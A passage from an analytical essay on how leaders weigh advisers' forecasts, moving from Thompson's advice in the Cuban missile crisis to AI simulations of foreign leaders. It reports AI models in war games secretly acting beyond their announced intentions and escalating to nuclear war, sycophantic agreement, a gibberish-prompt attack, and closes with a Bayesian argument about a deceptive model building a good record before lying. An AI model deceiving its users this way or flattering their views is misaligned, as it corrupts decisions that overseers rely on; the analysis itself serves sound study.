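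The closest test involving real politicians is Kreutner and colleagues' *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), in which a language model predicted the votes of members of the parliament from descriptions of them. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) reports the result as a weighted F1 score of 0.793, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of predicted votes of each kind that were correct with the share of actual votes of that kind that the model correctly predicted.

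That is a good result, but members of the European Parliament usually vote with their party group, so a model that knows the group's position can predict most votes without understanding the individual. The same review warns that the results of such simulations change with the wording of the instructions, and that models drift towards progressive positions when researchers remove the description of the person. A government using a model to predict a conservative nationalist would have to worry about both problems.

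### Language models and an opponent's next move

In a crisis, the opponent also reacts and may try to mislead. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne numbered the options, with 450 for the first that used nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions.

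| Model | Average error in forecasting the opponent | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

Payne considers the models generally accurate. The numbers are hard to judge without a simple baseline, such as always predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move. The last column matters most in a crisis because it counts how often a model badly underestimated what the opponent would do next.

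Some of the worst errors came in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of those it played against other models, but it became far more aggressive when it was about to lose on time. In one game it had often carried out less than it threatened, and on turn 19 of 20 Gemini forecast a large conventional mobilisation. GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign instead. One of the random accidents Payne had built into the game then turned the campaign into all-out war, so part of the error was bad luck. But Gemini had already failed to predict the nuclear attack because it expected past caution to continue, much as American analysts had when they missed the missiles in September 1962.

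The models also coped poorly with deception. At low stakes Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, which built trust. Once the game reached nuclear threats, it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents never adapted. At one point GPT-5.2 attributed this mismatch to poor self-control, although it was deliberate.

All of these forecasts were about other models, which may be easier or harder to predict than people. Thompson predicted that a leader would give something up, and Payne's simulation never tested that kind of forecast. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them in any game. A model that never concedes would also have been a poor stand-in for Khrushchev on 28 October.

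The models in Payne's games are no longer the newest, and three of the four in the World Cup test came from later generations of the same families. Newer models may forecast opponents better, but their progress on ForecastBench does not show this, because a model can estimate car sales very well and still fail to detect that a cornered opponent has stopped being cautious.

### Real leaders after the training data ends

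None of these studies tests whether a model can predict what a real national leader will decide after the model's training data ends. ForecastBench uses future events, but its overall scores mix any government decisions with economic statistics and share prices. Kreutner and colleagues studied real politicians' routine votes, and Payne studied invented crises with no human leaders.

Past crises cannot show how accurately a current language model predicts particular people. Its training data includes many accounts of October 1962, so if someone asks what Khrushchev will do next, it can reproduce what those accounts say he did. Removing the names and dates would help only if the model could not identify the crisis from the remaining details.

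In a proper test, researchers would ask about named leaders' decisions in advance, such as whether a president will accept a ceasefire by a certain date. They would record probabilities from the model, from people who know the leader and from forecasters who don't. They should also question a second copy of the model that is given only the leader's country and office, as the digital-twin study did with demographic facts. If the second copy did equally well, the first would not be using any other information about the leader.

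Such a test would need a lot of decisions. Someone who answers 20 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin will get at least 12 right about a quarter of the time, so 12 correct forecasts out of 20 would be weak evidence of skill. Few leaders face 20 comparable crises, so researchers would have to pool many leaders to get a clear result. They might then learn that a model predicts leaders well on average, without learning whether it predicts the particular leader in question well.

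## How much weight one adviser's reading deserves and receives

Kennedy had to decide how much weight to give Thompson's opinion, but he could not look up how often Thompson had been right, and neither man put a number on the chance that Khrushchev would settle. Invented numbers make it easier to see what the right weight depends on.

### From a forecast to a belief

Suppose Kennedy thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Khrushchev will settle for a pledge not to invade Cuba. An adviser then tells him that Khrushchev will settle. Kennedy needs to know how often this adviser predicts a settlement when one is coming, and how often he predicts one when it isn't. Say the answers are 80 per cent and 40 per cent.

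In 100 such crises, Khrushchev would settle in 20, and the adviser would predict it in 16 of those. Khrushchev would refuse in the other 80, and the adviser would wrongly predict a settlement in 32. Kennedy would therefore hear "he will settle" 48 times, and it would be true 16 times, or one time in three. Hearing it should raise his estimate of the chance of a settlement from 20 per cent to 33.

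Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.33

The rule is simpler to apply using odds. A 20 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 4. The adviser is twice as likely to predict a settlement when one is coming as when it isn't, so when he predicts one, Kennedy doubles the odds to 1 to 2, a one-in-three chance. Only that ratio determines how much the prediction changes the odds. An adviser who predicts a settlement in every crisis foresees every settlement, but his ratio is one, so his prediction leaves Kennedy at 20 per cent.

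Kennedy would rarely know the ratio. Suppose he thinks the adviser is equally likely to have the 80 and 40 per cent rates or to predict a settlement every time. The same words should then raise his estimate only to 24 per cent. A record as thin as Thompson's therefore matters even if nothing in it counts against him.

Kennedy also had to avoid counting the same evidence twice. He had read Khrushchev's private letter himself. If his 20 per cent estimate already took account of the letter, Thompson's reminder of the offer in it gave him no reason to change that estimate. Thompson's view of what Khrushchev needed to be able to say at home could be a reason to change it, because it was new to Kennedy.

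Agreement between advisers can mislead in the same way. If two advisers with the 80 and 40 per cent rates had independently reached the same forecast, Kennedy should have raised his estimate to 50 per cent, but if one was only repeating the other's reasoning, he should have kept it at 33 per cent. Thompson and Bohlen were closer to a single source than to two independent ones.

### Advisers who lean one way

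An adviser who usually expects Khrushchev to refuse might predict a settlement in only 40 per cent of the cases where one is coming, and in 5 per cent of the cases where it isn't. If he says that Khrushchev will settle, Kennedy should raise his estimate of the chance of a settlement from 20 per cent to 67 per cent. The table compares him with other invented advisers.

| Invented adviser | Predicts a settlement when one is coming | Predicts a settlement when it isn't | Kennedy's belief after "he will settle" | Kennedy's belief after "he will refuse" |
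|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% |
| Always hopeful | 100% | 100% | 20% | Never says it |
| Sceptical | 40% | 5% | 67% | 14% |
| Sceptical, but no more skilled than the hopeful adviser | 60% | 20% | 43% | 11% |

The last row shows that bias alone explains only part of the jump to 67 per cent. The adviser in that row makes the hopeful man's errors in reverse, missing 40 per cent of settlements and wrongly predicting a settlement in 20 per cent of refusals. Reversing the errors raises the figure by ten percentage points, from 33 to 43. Reaching 67 per cent requires a sceptic who almost never wrongly predicts a settlement. That sceptic would also seldom give Kennedy good news, because he would predict a settlement in only 12 crises out of 100.

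The political scientist Randall Calvert formalised this idea in *The value of biased information* (1985), which models a rational decision-maker who has to use imperfect advice. His most surprising result was that such a person should sometimes seek out sources who share their own inclination, a habit known as "bolstering". Psychologists had usually explained this habit by the limits of human reasoning, but Calvert derived it without assuming that biased advice was cheaper or had any value in itself.

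The invented advisers show how this can happen. Suppose Kennedy thinks a settlement is 20 per cent likely and will make an offer only if the chance is above 50 per cent, so he is inclined against it. The hopeful adviser can't change his decision, because his endorsement would raise Kennedy's estimate only to 33 per cent and his warning would lower it to 8. The sceptic can, because his endorsement would raise it to 67. Now suppose Kennedy will make the offer at anything above 10 per cent, so he is inclined to make it. Only the hopeful adviser can stop him, because his warning would lower the estimate to 8 per cent, while the sceptic's would lower it only to 14. In both cases, Kennedy learns more from the adviser who shares his inclination, because only that adviser's disagreement would change his mind.

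*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies Calvert's model to foreign policy and to three historical decisions. Myers argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a policy's dangers in advance, which a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot do. She thought this was especially useful to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes.

The argument requires the leader to know which way the adviser leans and to be able to tell a real surprise from a tactical one. Advisers know that leaders discount what they say, and may choose their words accordingly. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025) modelled a leader with one adviser who shares his aims but knows less, and another who knows more but is more biased. They found that as the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do best to stop consulting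 the loyal one. In models of this kind, a biased adviser is honest when a lie would push the leader further than the adviser wants. A leader who has already heard from somebody else responds less to each new report, so the biased adviser can exaggerate more safely. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the better-informed adviser.

### Which kind of adviser Thompson was

On Turkey, Thompson resembled the hopeful adviser. He disliked the trade partly for reasons unrelated to Khrushchev's state of mind, which gave him a motive to believe it was unnecessary. Kennedy could have expected him to call it unnecessary even in many situations where Khrushchev was going to insist on it.

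Thompson was closer to the sceptic on whether to keep negotiating at all. He had supported a declaration of war in the first days of the crisis and still leaned towards attacking an anti-aircraft site. His view that Khrushchev might still settle peacefully therefore carried more weight than it would have coming from Adlai Stevenson, who had favoured diplomacy throughout. This made it better evidence for postponing an attack than for keeping the Jupiters out of a deal.

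Thompson's wording weakened his advice on both counts. A hopeful adviser will say "there's still a chance" in almost any crisis that isn't already lost, so those words have a likelihood ratio not far above one. If Kennedy had pressed for odds, Thompson might have said "about one in four" or "better than even", which would have been very different advice.

McCone gave the best example of a sceptic's endorsement that day when he said he was willing to give up the Jupiters. Because he usually favoured force against Cuba, his willingness was a reason to think the trade was worth making. By Calvert's reasoning, his view deserved more notice than it got, but Kennedy was out of the room when he gave it.

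### What a mistake would cost

Kennedy could reasonably act on a forecast without believing it. Suppose that an offer limited to Cuba brings a gain of 10 if Khrushchev accepts, because the missiles leave without any bargain over an ally's defences. If he refuses, Kennedy loses 2 for the day's delay, but that bargain is still available. If *p* is the chance that Khrushchev accepts, the offer is worth making when 10*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 2/12, about 17 per cent.

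Kennedy's initial estimate of 20 per cent was already past that threshold, so on these numbers he should have sent the letter without asking Thompson. A forecast changes a decision only if the threshold falls between the leader's estimates before and after hearing it. The hopeful adviser raises Kennedy's estimate from 20 to 33 per cent, so his forecast would have changed the decision only if the loss from failure had been between 2.5 and 5.

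Waiting may well have done that much harm, since more missiles were becoming ready to fire. How much Thompson's advice mattered therefore depends on how much harm Kennedy thought a weekend's delay would do, which had nothing to do with Thompson's knowledge of Khrushchev.

Kennedy then limited the harm that would follow if Thompson was wrong, by demanding a halt to work on the sites and preparing a way to trade missiles through the United Nations. The private promise about the Jupiters also limited that harm, and it made an agreement more likely. A leader who can't tell how good his adviser is can often limit the harm from a wrong forecast more easily than he can improve the forecast.

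The other things Thompson recommended would have raised the stakes. Suppose Kennedy attacks an anti-aircraft site because he expects Khrushchev to give way, and that a mistake means a loss of 100 because Khrushchev retaliates. The threshold becomes 100/110, or 91 per cent. Even the sceptic's endorsement leaves Kennedy far short of it. Starting from 20 per cent, he would need an adviser who was 40 times as likely to predict success when Khrushchev would give way as when he wouldn't. An adviser would meet that standard if he predicted success in 80 per cent of the cases where Khrushchev would give way and 2 per cent of the cases where he would refuse. To be reasonably sure that the second figure was no higher than 2 per cent, Kennedy would have to see the adviser judge about 150 refusals correctly without a mistake. Nobody had a record like that on Khrushchev, who had been in power for less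 than ten years.

The figure of 100 is arbitrary, and a nuclear war would be far more than ten times as bad as a clean settlement would be good. If the harm is set at 10,000, the threshold is 99.9 per cent. Kennedy still didn't need near-certainty for every step, because waiting and trading also carried some risk of war, and only the extra risk from acting on the forecast counts. That extra risk was small for the letter but plainly not for an attack on Soviet soldiers.

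### Measuring how far people move

Psychologists measure how people use advice by asking them for an estimate, showing them an adviser's estimate and letting them revise their own. The *weight of advice* is the distance a person moves divided by the distance between their first estimate and the adviser's. If Kennedy starts with a probability of 20 per cent, hears 60 from an adviser and ends at 30, he has moved 10 points out of 40, and the weight is 0.25. The weight is zero if he ignores the adviser and one if he adopts the adviser's figure.

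In experiments of this kind, people commonly give their own estimate more weight than the adviser's, even when they would do better to average the two. One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but see only the adviser's conclusion. They also tend to give more weight to an adviser who sounds sure, which is sensible only if confident advisers are more accurate. Among the couples who guessed each other's opinions, the more confident people were not reliably more accurate.

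A low weight is correct if the adviser knows less than the leader or is relying on evidence the leader has already counted. The measure can also miss the value of advice altogether. Suppose that Khrushchev settles in 20 per cent of such crises, and that Kennedy and an adviser, using entirely separate evidence, each put the chance that he will settle this time at 60 per cent. Combining their evidence with Bayes' rule gives 90 per cent, but the weight of advice cannot be calculated because there is no gap between their estimates.

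Kennedy's expectations hardly changed in response to Thompson, so Thompson's reading had close to zero weight in his beliefs. It may still have had some weight in his decision, because he had little to lose by sending the letter, even with only a small chance that it would work.

### Experiments with human and AI advice

People can also trust advice too much or too little because of who or what gives it. Researchers call excessive reliance on a machine *automation bias*, and unwarranted rejection of one *algorithm aversion*. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to faulty automated identification and to crews' practice of leaving the automatic settings on. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe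 the opposite error. In 1988 the computer system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected its output and shot the plane down.

Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Participants practised on five aircraft, with feedback, and then judged ten more. After most of these judgements, a "team member", either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, recommended an answer, and the participant could keep the first answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as having undergone "extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing" it.

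Participants changed 23 per cent of their answers after advice. That figure includes occasions when the adviser agreed with them, so the rate was higher when the adviser disagreed. The description of the adviser's training raised the rate by less than two percentage points for both human and AI advisers. People followed a well-tested human more readily than a well-tested AI, but they preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training.

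Participants' knowledge of AI mattered more. Those with the least background in it changed their answers after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people who knew a little and fell to 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. The lower rate among the most knowledgeable doesn't by itself show better judgement, since people can also follow advice too seldom. But results from participants who had done badly in practice give some support to Horowitz and Kahn's view. In that group, only about half of the changes made by people with little AI background corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

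People who were good at the task generally took less advice. Those who had got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, against more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right. But participants followed the well-trained human analyst about 24 per cent of the time, however well they had done themselves. If leaders behave the same way, a human expert with good credentials will keep his influence even over a leader who has reason to trust his own judgement.

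Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked at the AI's advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye.

| | West Point cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
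| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The percentages in the first two rows are shares of all the trials counted, including those where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets were clearly harder to mislead, but they were no better at accepting the AI's help.

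However, the rejection rates are probably too high. Kahn and colleagues describe these as trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials, 1,592 for the public and 516 for the cadets, almost exactly matches the total number of easier trials with AI advice. If the count includes trials in which the two agreed, many of the "rejections" were people keeping a correct answer that the AI had confirmed. The finding about wrong advice is safer, because nobody can switch to a wrong answer they have already given.

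The cadets hardly distinguished between human and AI advisers, but they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That might be true outside the laboratory, since testing usually improves a system. In the experiment, though, the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right, so the cadets were responding to a label. Officials who hear that someone is the leading expert on a foreign leader are in much the same position if nobody has scored the expert's forecasts.

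It is hard to say how much of the cadets' advantage came from training. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and the public answered three years earlier, before chatbots were widespread. The public's practice scores were also barely better than guessing, although adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference.

Kennedy's problem also differed from aircraft recognition. Participants could compare the wings with a chart, and before getting any advice they had seen how well they performed. When the researchers hid more of the aircraft and shortened the time, people changed their answers three or four percentage points more often, so they relied somewhat more on advice that was harder to check. Nobody could check what Khrushchev would accept. But Thompson gave some reasons that Kennedy could check, while the advisers in the experiment gave none.

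### What moved American presidents

Presidents listen to their advisers, and the advisers' general attitude to using force seems to make a large difference. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making* (2024), Jost, Kertzer and colleagues collected records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. In a sample of 258 meetings, about a third of the presidents' contributions asked for information or opinions, and participants disagreed with one another in 64 per cent of the meetings.

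The researchers estimated how hawkish, or inclined to favour force, each of 1,134 people was. Because they could not survey officials who had died, they used Cold War surveys of American foreign-policy leaders to learn which backgrounds went with hawkish answers, then predicted each official's views from facts such as party, education and military service. Finally, they examined 950 decisions about adversaries, of which 702 were conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force, and 248 were cooperative.

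| Change in the meeting | Predicted conflictual decisions per meeting |
|---|---|
| From the most dovish advisers to the most hawkish | 0.136 to 0.420 |
| From the most dovish president to the most hawkish | 0.262 to 0.278 |

The first change triples the number of conflictual decisions, while the second is too small to distinguish from no effect. The calculation gives more weight to advisers who spoke more, and accounts for the meeting's subject and the departments represented. The pattern also held during crises. When the researchers ignored the meetings and looked only at who held the senior posts each month, more hawkish advisers were still associated with more military disputes.

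This is good evidence that advisers matter, but weaker evidence that presidents don't. The sample has only eight presidents, and 417 of the 950 decisions come from Eisenhower's meetings. The tripling is also the difference between the two extremes, which few presidents would experience. Views varied much more within administrations than between them, but a president who already wants to act may call on his hawks more often, and a record of the agenda does not show that.

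In the study, advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 per cent more likely to recommend conflict than those at the 20th. Jost and colleagues point out that a hawk might be more persuasive if he argued for restraint, but on average hawks did not do this. Presidents therefore heard few of the surprising endorsements that, by Calvert's argument, should have moved them most. Biography can mislead in individual cases, and Thompson's career in diplomacy would have hidden his readiness to use force.

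None of this measures whether the hawks read adversaries better. In *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Schub reports related research on why some advisers win, based on a random sample from more than 2,000 presidential deliberations in the same period. Hawkish advisers had more influence, as did a separate group who put more effort into preparing for meetings. Hawks succeeded because others deferred to them, especially conservative leaders who admired the traits they associated with hawkishness. Neither greater experience nor social connections gave an adviser more influence.

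That result suggests that presidents don't always listen most to the people who know most. It doesn't quite settle the matter for adversary specialists, because long government service is not the same as long acquaintance with Khrushchev. But specialists may also be at a disadvantage because their subject is harder to be sure about. In American crises of the Cold War, diplomats talked more than military officials about an adversary's politics, including its leaders' resolve, and less about its forces. They also expressed more uncertainty, which was reasonable, because a U-2 can't photograph resolve as it can missiles. If listeners reward confidence, a specialist who admits uncertainty will lose influence to a colleague who has an easier subject or is willing to overstate what they know.

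The balance of experience between a president and his advisers might also matter, as the political scientist Elizabeth Saunders (2017) suggests in *No Substitute for Experience*. An inexperienced president could find it harder to judge what his advisers tell him. Kennedy's growing confidence after the Bay of Pigs may have helped him resist his advisers in October 1962. But when Jost and colleagues used their records to test whether a president's experience generally makes a difference, they found that hawkish advisers pushed decisions in their direction about as much under experienced presidents as under inexperienced ones.

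Presidents also give way to advisers for reasons other than persuasion. Saunders (2018), in *Leaders, Advisers, and the Political Origins of Elite Support for War*, used a survey experiment and a historical case to study how advisers' views reach the public. An adviser who breaks with the president over the use of force can turn public opinion against him, so a president may make concessions to keep the adviser's support. *The Insiders' Game* (Saunders, 2024) extends the argument to legislators and military officials, with whom leaders also have to bargain for support for a war. *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) includes the advice itself, control of the agenda and political pressure among the sources of advisers' influence.

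Thompson had little political power of this kind, since voters would hardly have noticed if he resigned. The Joint Chiefs and the better-known members of the ExComm could have done Kennedy much more harm by saying he had sold out Turkey. If Kennedy sent the letter partly to keep their support, as Stern believes, Thompson's forecast may have been most useful to him as a respectable reason for sending it.

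## AI models of foreign leaders in the adviser's role

CIA analysts can now question a chatbot that answers as a foreign president or prime minister. *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (New York Times, January 2025) reported that the agency had spent two years developing it. William Burns, whose own reading of Putin had proved right, was director for most of that time. The agency's analysts already write profiles of foreign leaders, using spies' reports and public information, to predict what they will do. The chatbot helps with this work.

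Nand Mulchandani, the CIA's chief technology officer, praised how quickly and cheaply the agency had deployed the tool, but he gave no figures on how often its answers are right. The agency also did not disclose what technology the tool uses or whether contractors worked on it, according to Nover's *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a virtual president draws on intercepted conversations or mostly on public speeches. Burns's successor, John Ratcliffe, wants to go faster. "We simply can’t afford to wait for a risk-free approach," he said in mid-2026, according to DiMolfetta's *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (2026).

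The CIA has published more about Snow Globe, a research project it runs with In-Q-Tel, a venture fund it helped to found. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan et al., 2025) describes war games in which language models play characters who can make any move. Some of the characters were historical foreign leaders. The team built them from public sources such as Wikipedia, using descriptions of each leader's politics, leadership style and decision-making.

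In April 2025, six people played one of these games with AI assistants advising them. Everyone who answered the survey afterwards agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate", but the fractions Brennan and colleagues report, such as three-quarters, suggest that only four of the six players answered. The crisis was also invented, so no real event could have proved an assistant wrong.

The most informative public trial so far is a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. ChatGPT played Russia against 15 military representatives of 12 NATO countries, in a crisis over a Russian drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. Wolfe (2026), in *Playing the Adversary*, explains that the institute's instructions assigned each Russian institution a numerical weight, the largest going to Putin's regime, and penalised escalation. When Norway tried to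 board the platform, the model sent armed coastguard ships to block it, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged film footage that made Norway look like the aggressor. The NATO officers and four outside experts on Russia found this mixture of pressure and deniability realistic. They were judging whether Russia might plausibly act this way, which is much easier than predicting what it would do.

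DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has a more ambitious programme called Kallisti. The agency asked for an "algorithmic theory of mind" that would predict what an adversary will do by modelling what it believes about a situation and how it weighs risks and rewards (DARPA, 2025). Keller (2025), in *Wanted*, reports that proposals were due in April 2025 and that the programme lasts 30 months, so on that schedule it cannot finish before October 2027.

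| System | What goes in | What comes out | Intended users | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA leader chatbot | Undisclosed | Answers in the leader's voice | CIA analysts | None |
| Snow Globe | Short public descriptions of leaders; a scenario | Moves and advice in war games | Intelligence officers, in experiments | Players' opinions |
| National Security Institute's Russia | A scenario, weights for institutions, a penalty for escalation | One Russian decision per turn | War-game players | Experts' opinions of its realism |
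| Kallisti | Algorithms combined with human expertise | An adversary's likely beliefs and actions | National security officials | None |

Researchers and businesses are trying similar things. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) had language models choose economic, security and diplomatic actions for five governments at once, based on country profiles and a list of past incidents. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first AI-enabled war game, in which it tried out language models for the full range of war-gaming jobs. In *Ask Xi Jinping about U.S. Trade*, Modlin offers a model of the Chinese leader to analysts in finance, business and national security. None of these projects appears to have published forecasts about a real leader together with what that leader later did.

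### Compared with Thompson

Thompson had talked with Khrushchev for five years, and could ask him a question over supper and watch his reaction. A model can only use what other people have recorded, though a government may have a lot of recordings to give it. An essay on AI agents in diplomacy from Harvard's Belfer Center describes how officials could practise for a negotiation against an avatar built from a rival's speeches, videos, emails and telephone calls. With such material, a virtual Khrushchev might have revealed things the real one hid from Thompson. But the Americans had no recording of the Presidium in 1962, and a government that had one would learn most of what it needed by listening to it.

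A model's clearest advantage is how much it can read. Thompson's theory about Berlin drew partly on secret Soviet warnings he had read. A model could read every such warning in minutes, along with years of Khrushchev's speeches in Russian. Thompson also happened to know about Lippmann's column and Kreisky's speech. A model searching that week's newspapers for proposals to trade missiles would very likely have found both.

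Thompson could also give reasons, some of which Kennedy could check against Khrushchev's letters. ChatGPT did worse at this in the Arctic game. Its instructions required a rationale of two or three sentences each turn, but it usually described what the move would accomplish without explaining why it chose that move over another. The experts on Russia considered this a major weakness, because the main task in a real crisis is working out an adversary's intentions.

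Researchers can find out what drives a model's answers by asking it the same question hundreds of times with the facts varied, which nobody could have done with Thompson. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) told 20 models to act as a country's leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied five facts, including the probability of success and the level of civilian casualties, in all 32 possible combinations, and every model answered each one ten times. By comparing the answers, Chupilkin measured how much each fact mattered without relying on the model's own explanation. The probability of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models.

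Thompson would have had to face Kennedy if he was wrong, and he had as much to lose from a nuclear war as anyone in the room. A chatbot has no such stake, so the responsibility falls on the people who chose it and wrote its instructions, who can influence its answers a great deal. ChatGPT played a cautious Russia partly because the institute had penalised escalation. A president who is told that the model predicts Russian restraint needs to know whether somebody at the Pentagon wrote that restraint into its instructions.

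Models also depend more on human specialists than they appear to. A language model is trained on the specialists' books and articles. If analysts also give it their profile of a leader, it will repeat that profile in the first person, and they may mistake this for a second opinion. If the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA all consulted the same model, their agreement would be even weaker evidence than Thompson's and Bohlen's.

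### Imitating the public leader

On 27 October, a model built from Khrushchev's public statements would probably have predicted, as Kennedy did, that he would insist on the trade over Turkey. The evidence that he might not was in his private letter from the day before and, much more clearly, in remarks to the Presidium that no American had seen.

When her team started to build a model of Chinese decisions in war, Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war-gaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said a major question was whether it would represent how the Chinese military makes decisions or merely reflect what is accessible on the internet (The Washington Times, 2024). The difference between the two is largest for closed governments, which publish a lot to influence their readers and very little about their internal debates.

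The experts who reviewed the Arctic game noticed that ChatGPT's Russia never made a nuclear threat or responded out of proportion to a provocation. They thought that Russian leaders often care more about avoiding humiliation than about material costs, which is close to what Thompson believed about Khrushchev. The model also never approached another leader privately, although the missile crisis ended through a private channel of roughly that kind.

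Wolfe suggests adding a profile of the leader, covering his tolerance for risk and the insults that would make him lash out. This would probably make the game more lifelike. But somebody has to write the profile, and the forecast would be only as good as that person's understanding of Putin, so the government would still need an adviser like Thompson.

Some of the other faults came from using an old model. ChatGPT 4.0 offered Poland better terms for liquefied gas that Russia does not sell to Poland, and it justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" by citing a treaty that does not provide for one. Newer models make fewer mistakes like these, but they have no better access to what Putin says in private.

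A model's training can also affect how it plays a role. In the Snow Globe tests, the small model Mistral 7B kept drifting towards negotiation, even when playing characters who would not have negotiated. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier simulation of a 14-day crisis, in which one model escalated more than the others. It was also the only one whose developers had not used human feedback, a training method that rewards a model for giving answers people score highly. If a virtual leader becomes more or less warlike when officials switch models, then some of its behaviour reflects the model rather than the real leader.

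A leader who knows that Washington consults a model of him may publish statements to influence it, much as Khrushchev could influence what Thompson reported. Anyone who can alter the questions put to the model could interfere more crudely. Max Lamparth, a researcher at Stanford, told The Washington Times that adding "a few words of human-incomprehensible gibberish" could be enough to make a pacifist model escalate.

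### Telling users what they expect

Research that Chupilkin cites has found that language models tend to adjust their answers to what the user seems to believe. Suppose an official who wants to send the Cuba-only reply asks a virtual Khrushchev, "Would a promise not to invade let you tell your people you had saved Cuba?" The question already contains Thompson's whole theory, so the model only has to agree. An official who favours an air strike could ask whether Khrushchev would really risk Moscow for a few missile sites, and the same model might agree with him too.

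A model's tendency to lean towards the views of whoever is asking is worse than an ordinary bias, which a leader can allow for if he knows which way the adviser leans. Such a model will agree with whatever the leader already believes, so its agreement should not change his estimate.

In the April game, the Snow Globe players could choose their assistant's character, with options including a "Pacifist" and an "Aggressor". When a player asked the Aggressor for military options, it supplied a detailed list. Such a slant does no harm when the label is on the screen. It would do harm if an analyst kept rewording a question until the virtual leader gave the answer he wanted, and then passed on only that answer.

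The tone of the answers makes this harder to notice. The defence website War on the Rocks warns that AI players in war games make things up while sounding very confident. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, worries most about nuclear crises, in which AI advice could convince leaders that an enemy's forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they really are. Officials can reduce the problem fairly easily by having the questions written by someone who does not know what the leader wants to hear, and by asking each question in several opposing ways. If the forecast changes with the wording, they should give it very little weight.

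### Why a good record can prove too little

A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. If such a system played a foreign leader, it might have reason to answer ordinary questions well, since a good record would get it consulted in a crisis. It could then give a false answer on the one occasion when that served its own aims.

Suppose officials think there is a 5 per cent chance that their model is like this. They ask it 100 routine questions and it gets all of them right. If *q* is the probability that an honest model would manage this, it is also the probability that the deceptive one would, because the deceptive one has no reason to lie yet. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the model is deceptive:

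(0.05 × *q*) / (0.05 × *q* + 0.95 × *q*) = 0.05

The *q* cancels, and the officials should be exactly as suspicious as before. A thousand correct answers would make no difference either.

A perfect record can even slightly increase the suspicion of deception. Suppose the officials started with an 80 per cent chance that the model was honest and skilled, a 15 per cent chance that it was honest but poor at the job, and a 5 per cent chance that it was skilled and deceptive. A hundred correct answers practically rule out the poor model, which raises the chance of deception to 5 in 85, or almost 6 per cent. Calabria similarly argues that, in nuclear affairs, the sophistication that reduces an AI system's routine errors also makes it better at misleading people.

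The record does help if a deceptive model is slightly worse at routine questions. If an honest model answers 95 per cent of them correctly and a deceptive one 94 per cent, 100 correct answers in a row lower the probability that the model is deceptive from 5 per cent to about 2. But the officials would have to know about the difference, and a capable deceptive model might do just as well as an honest one.

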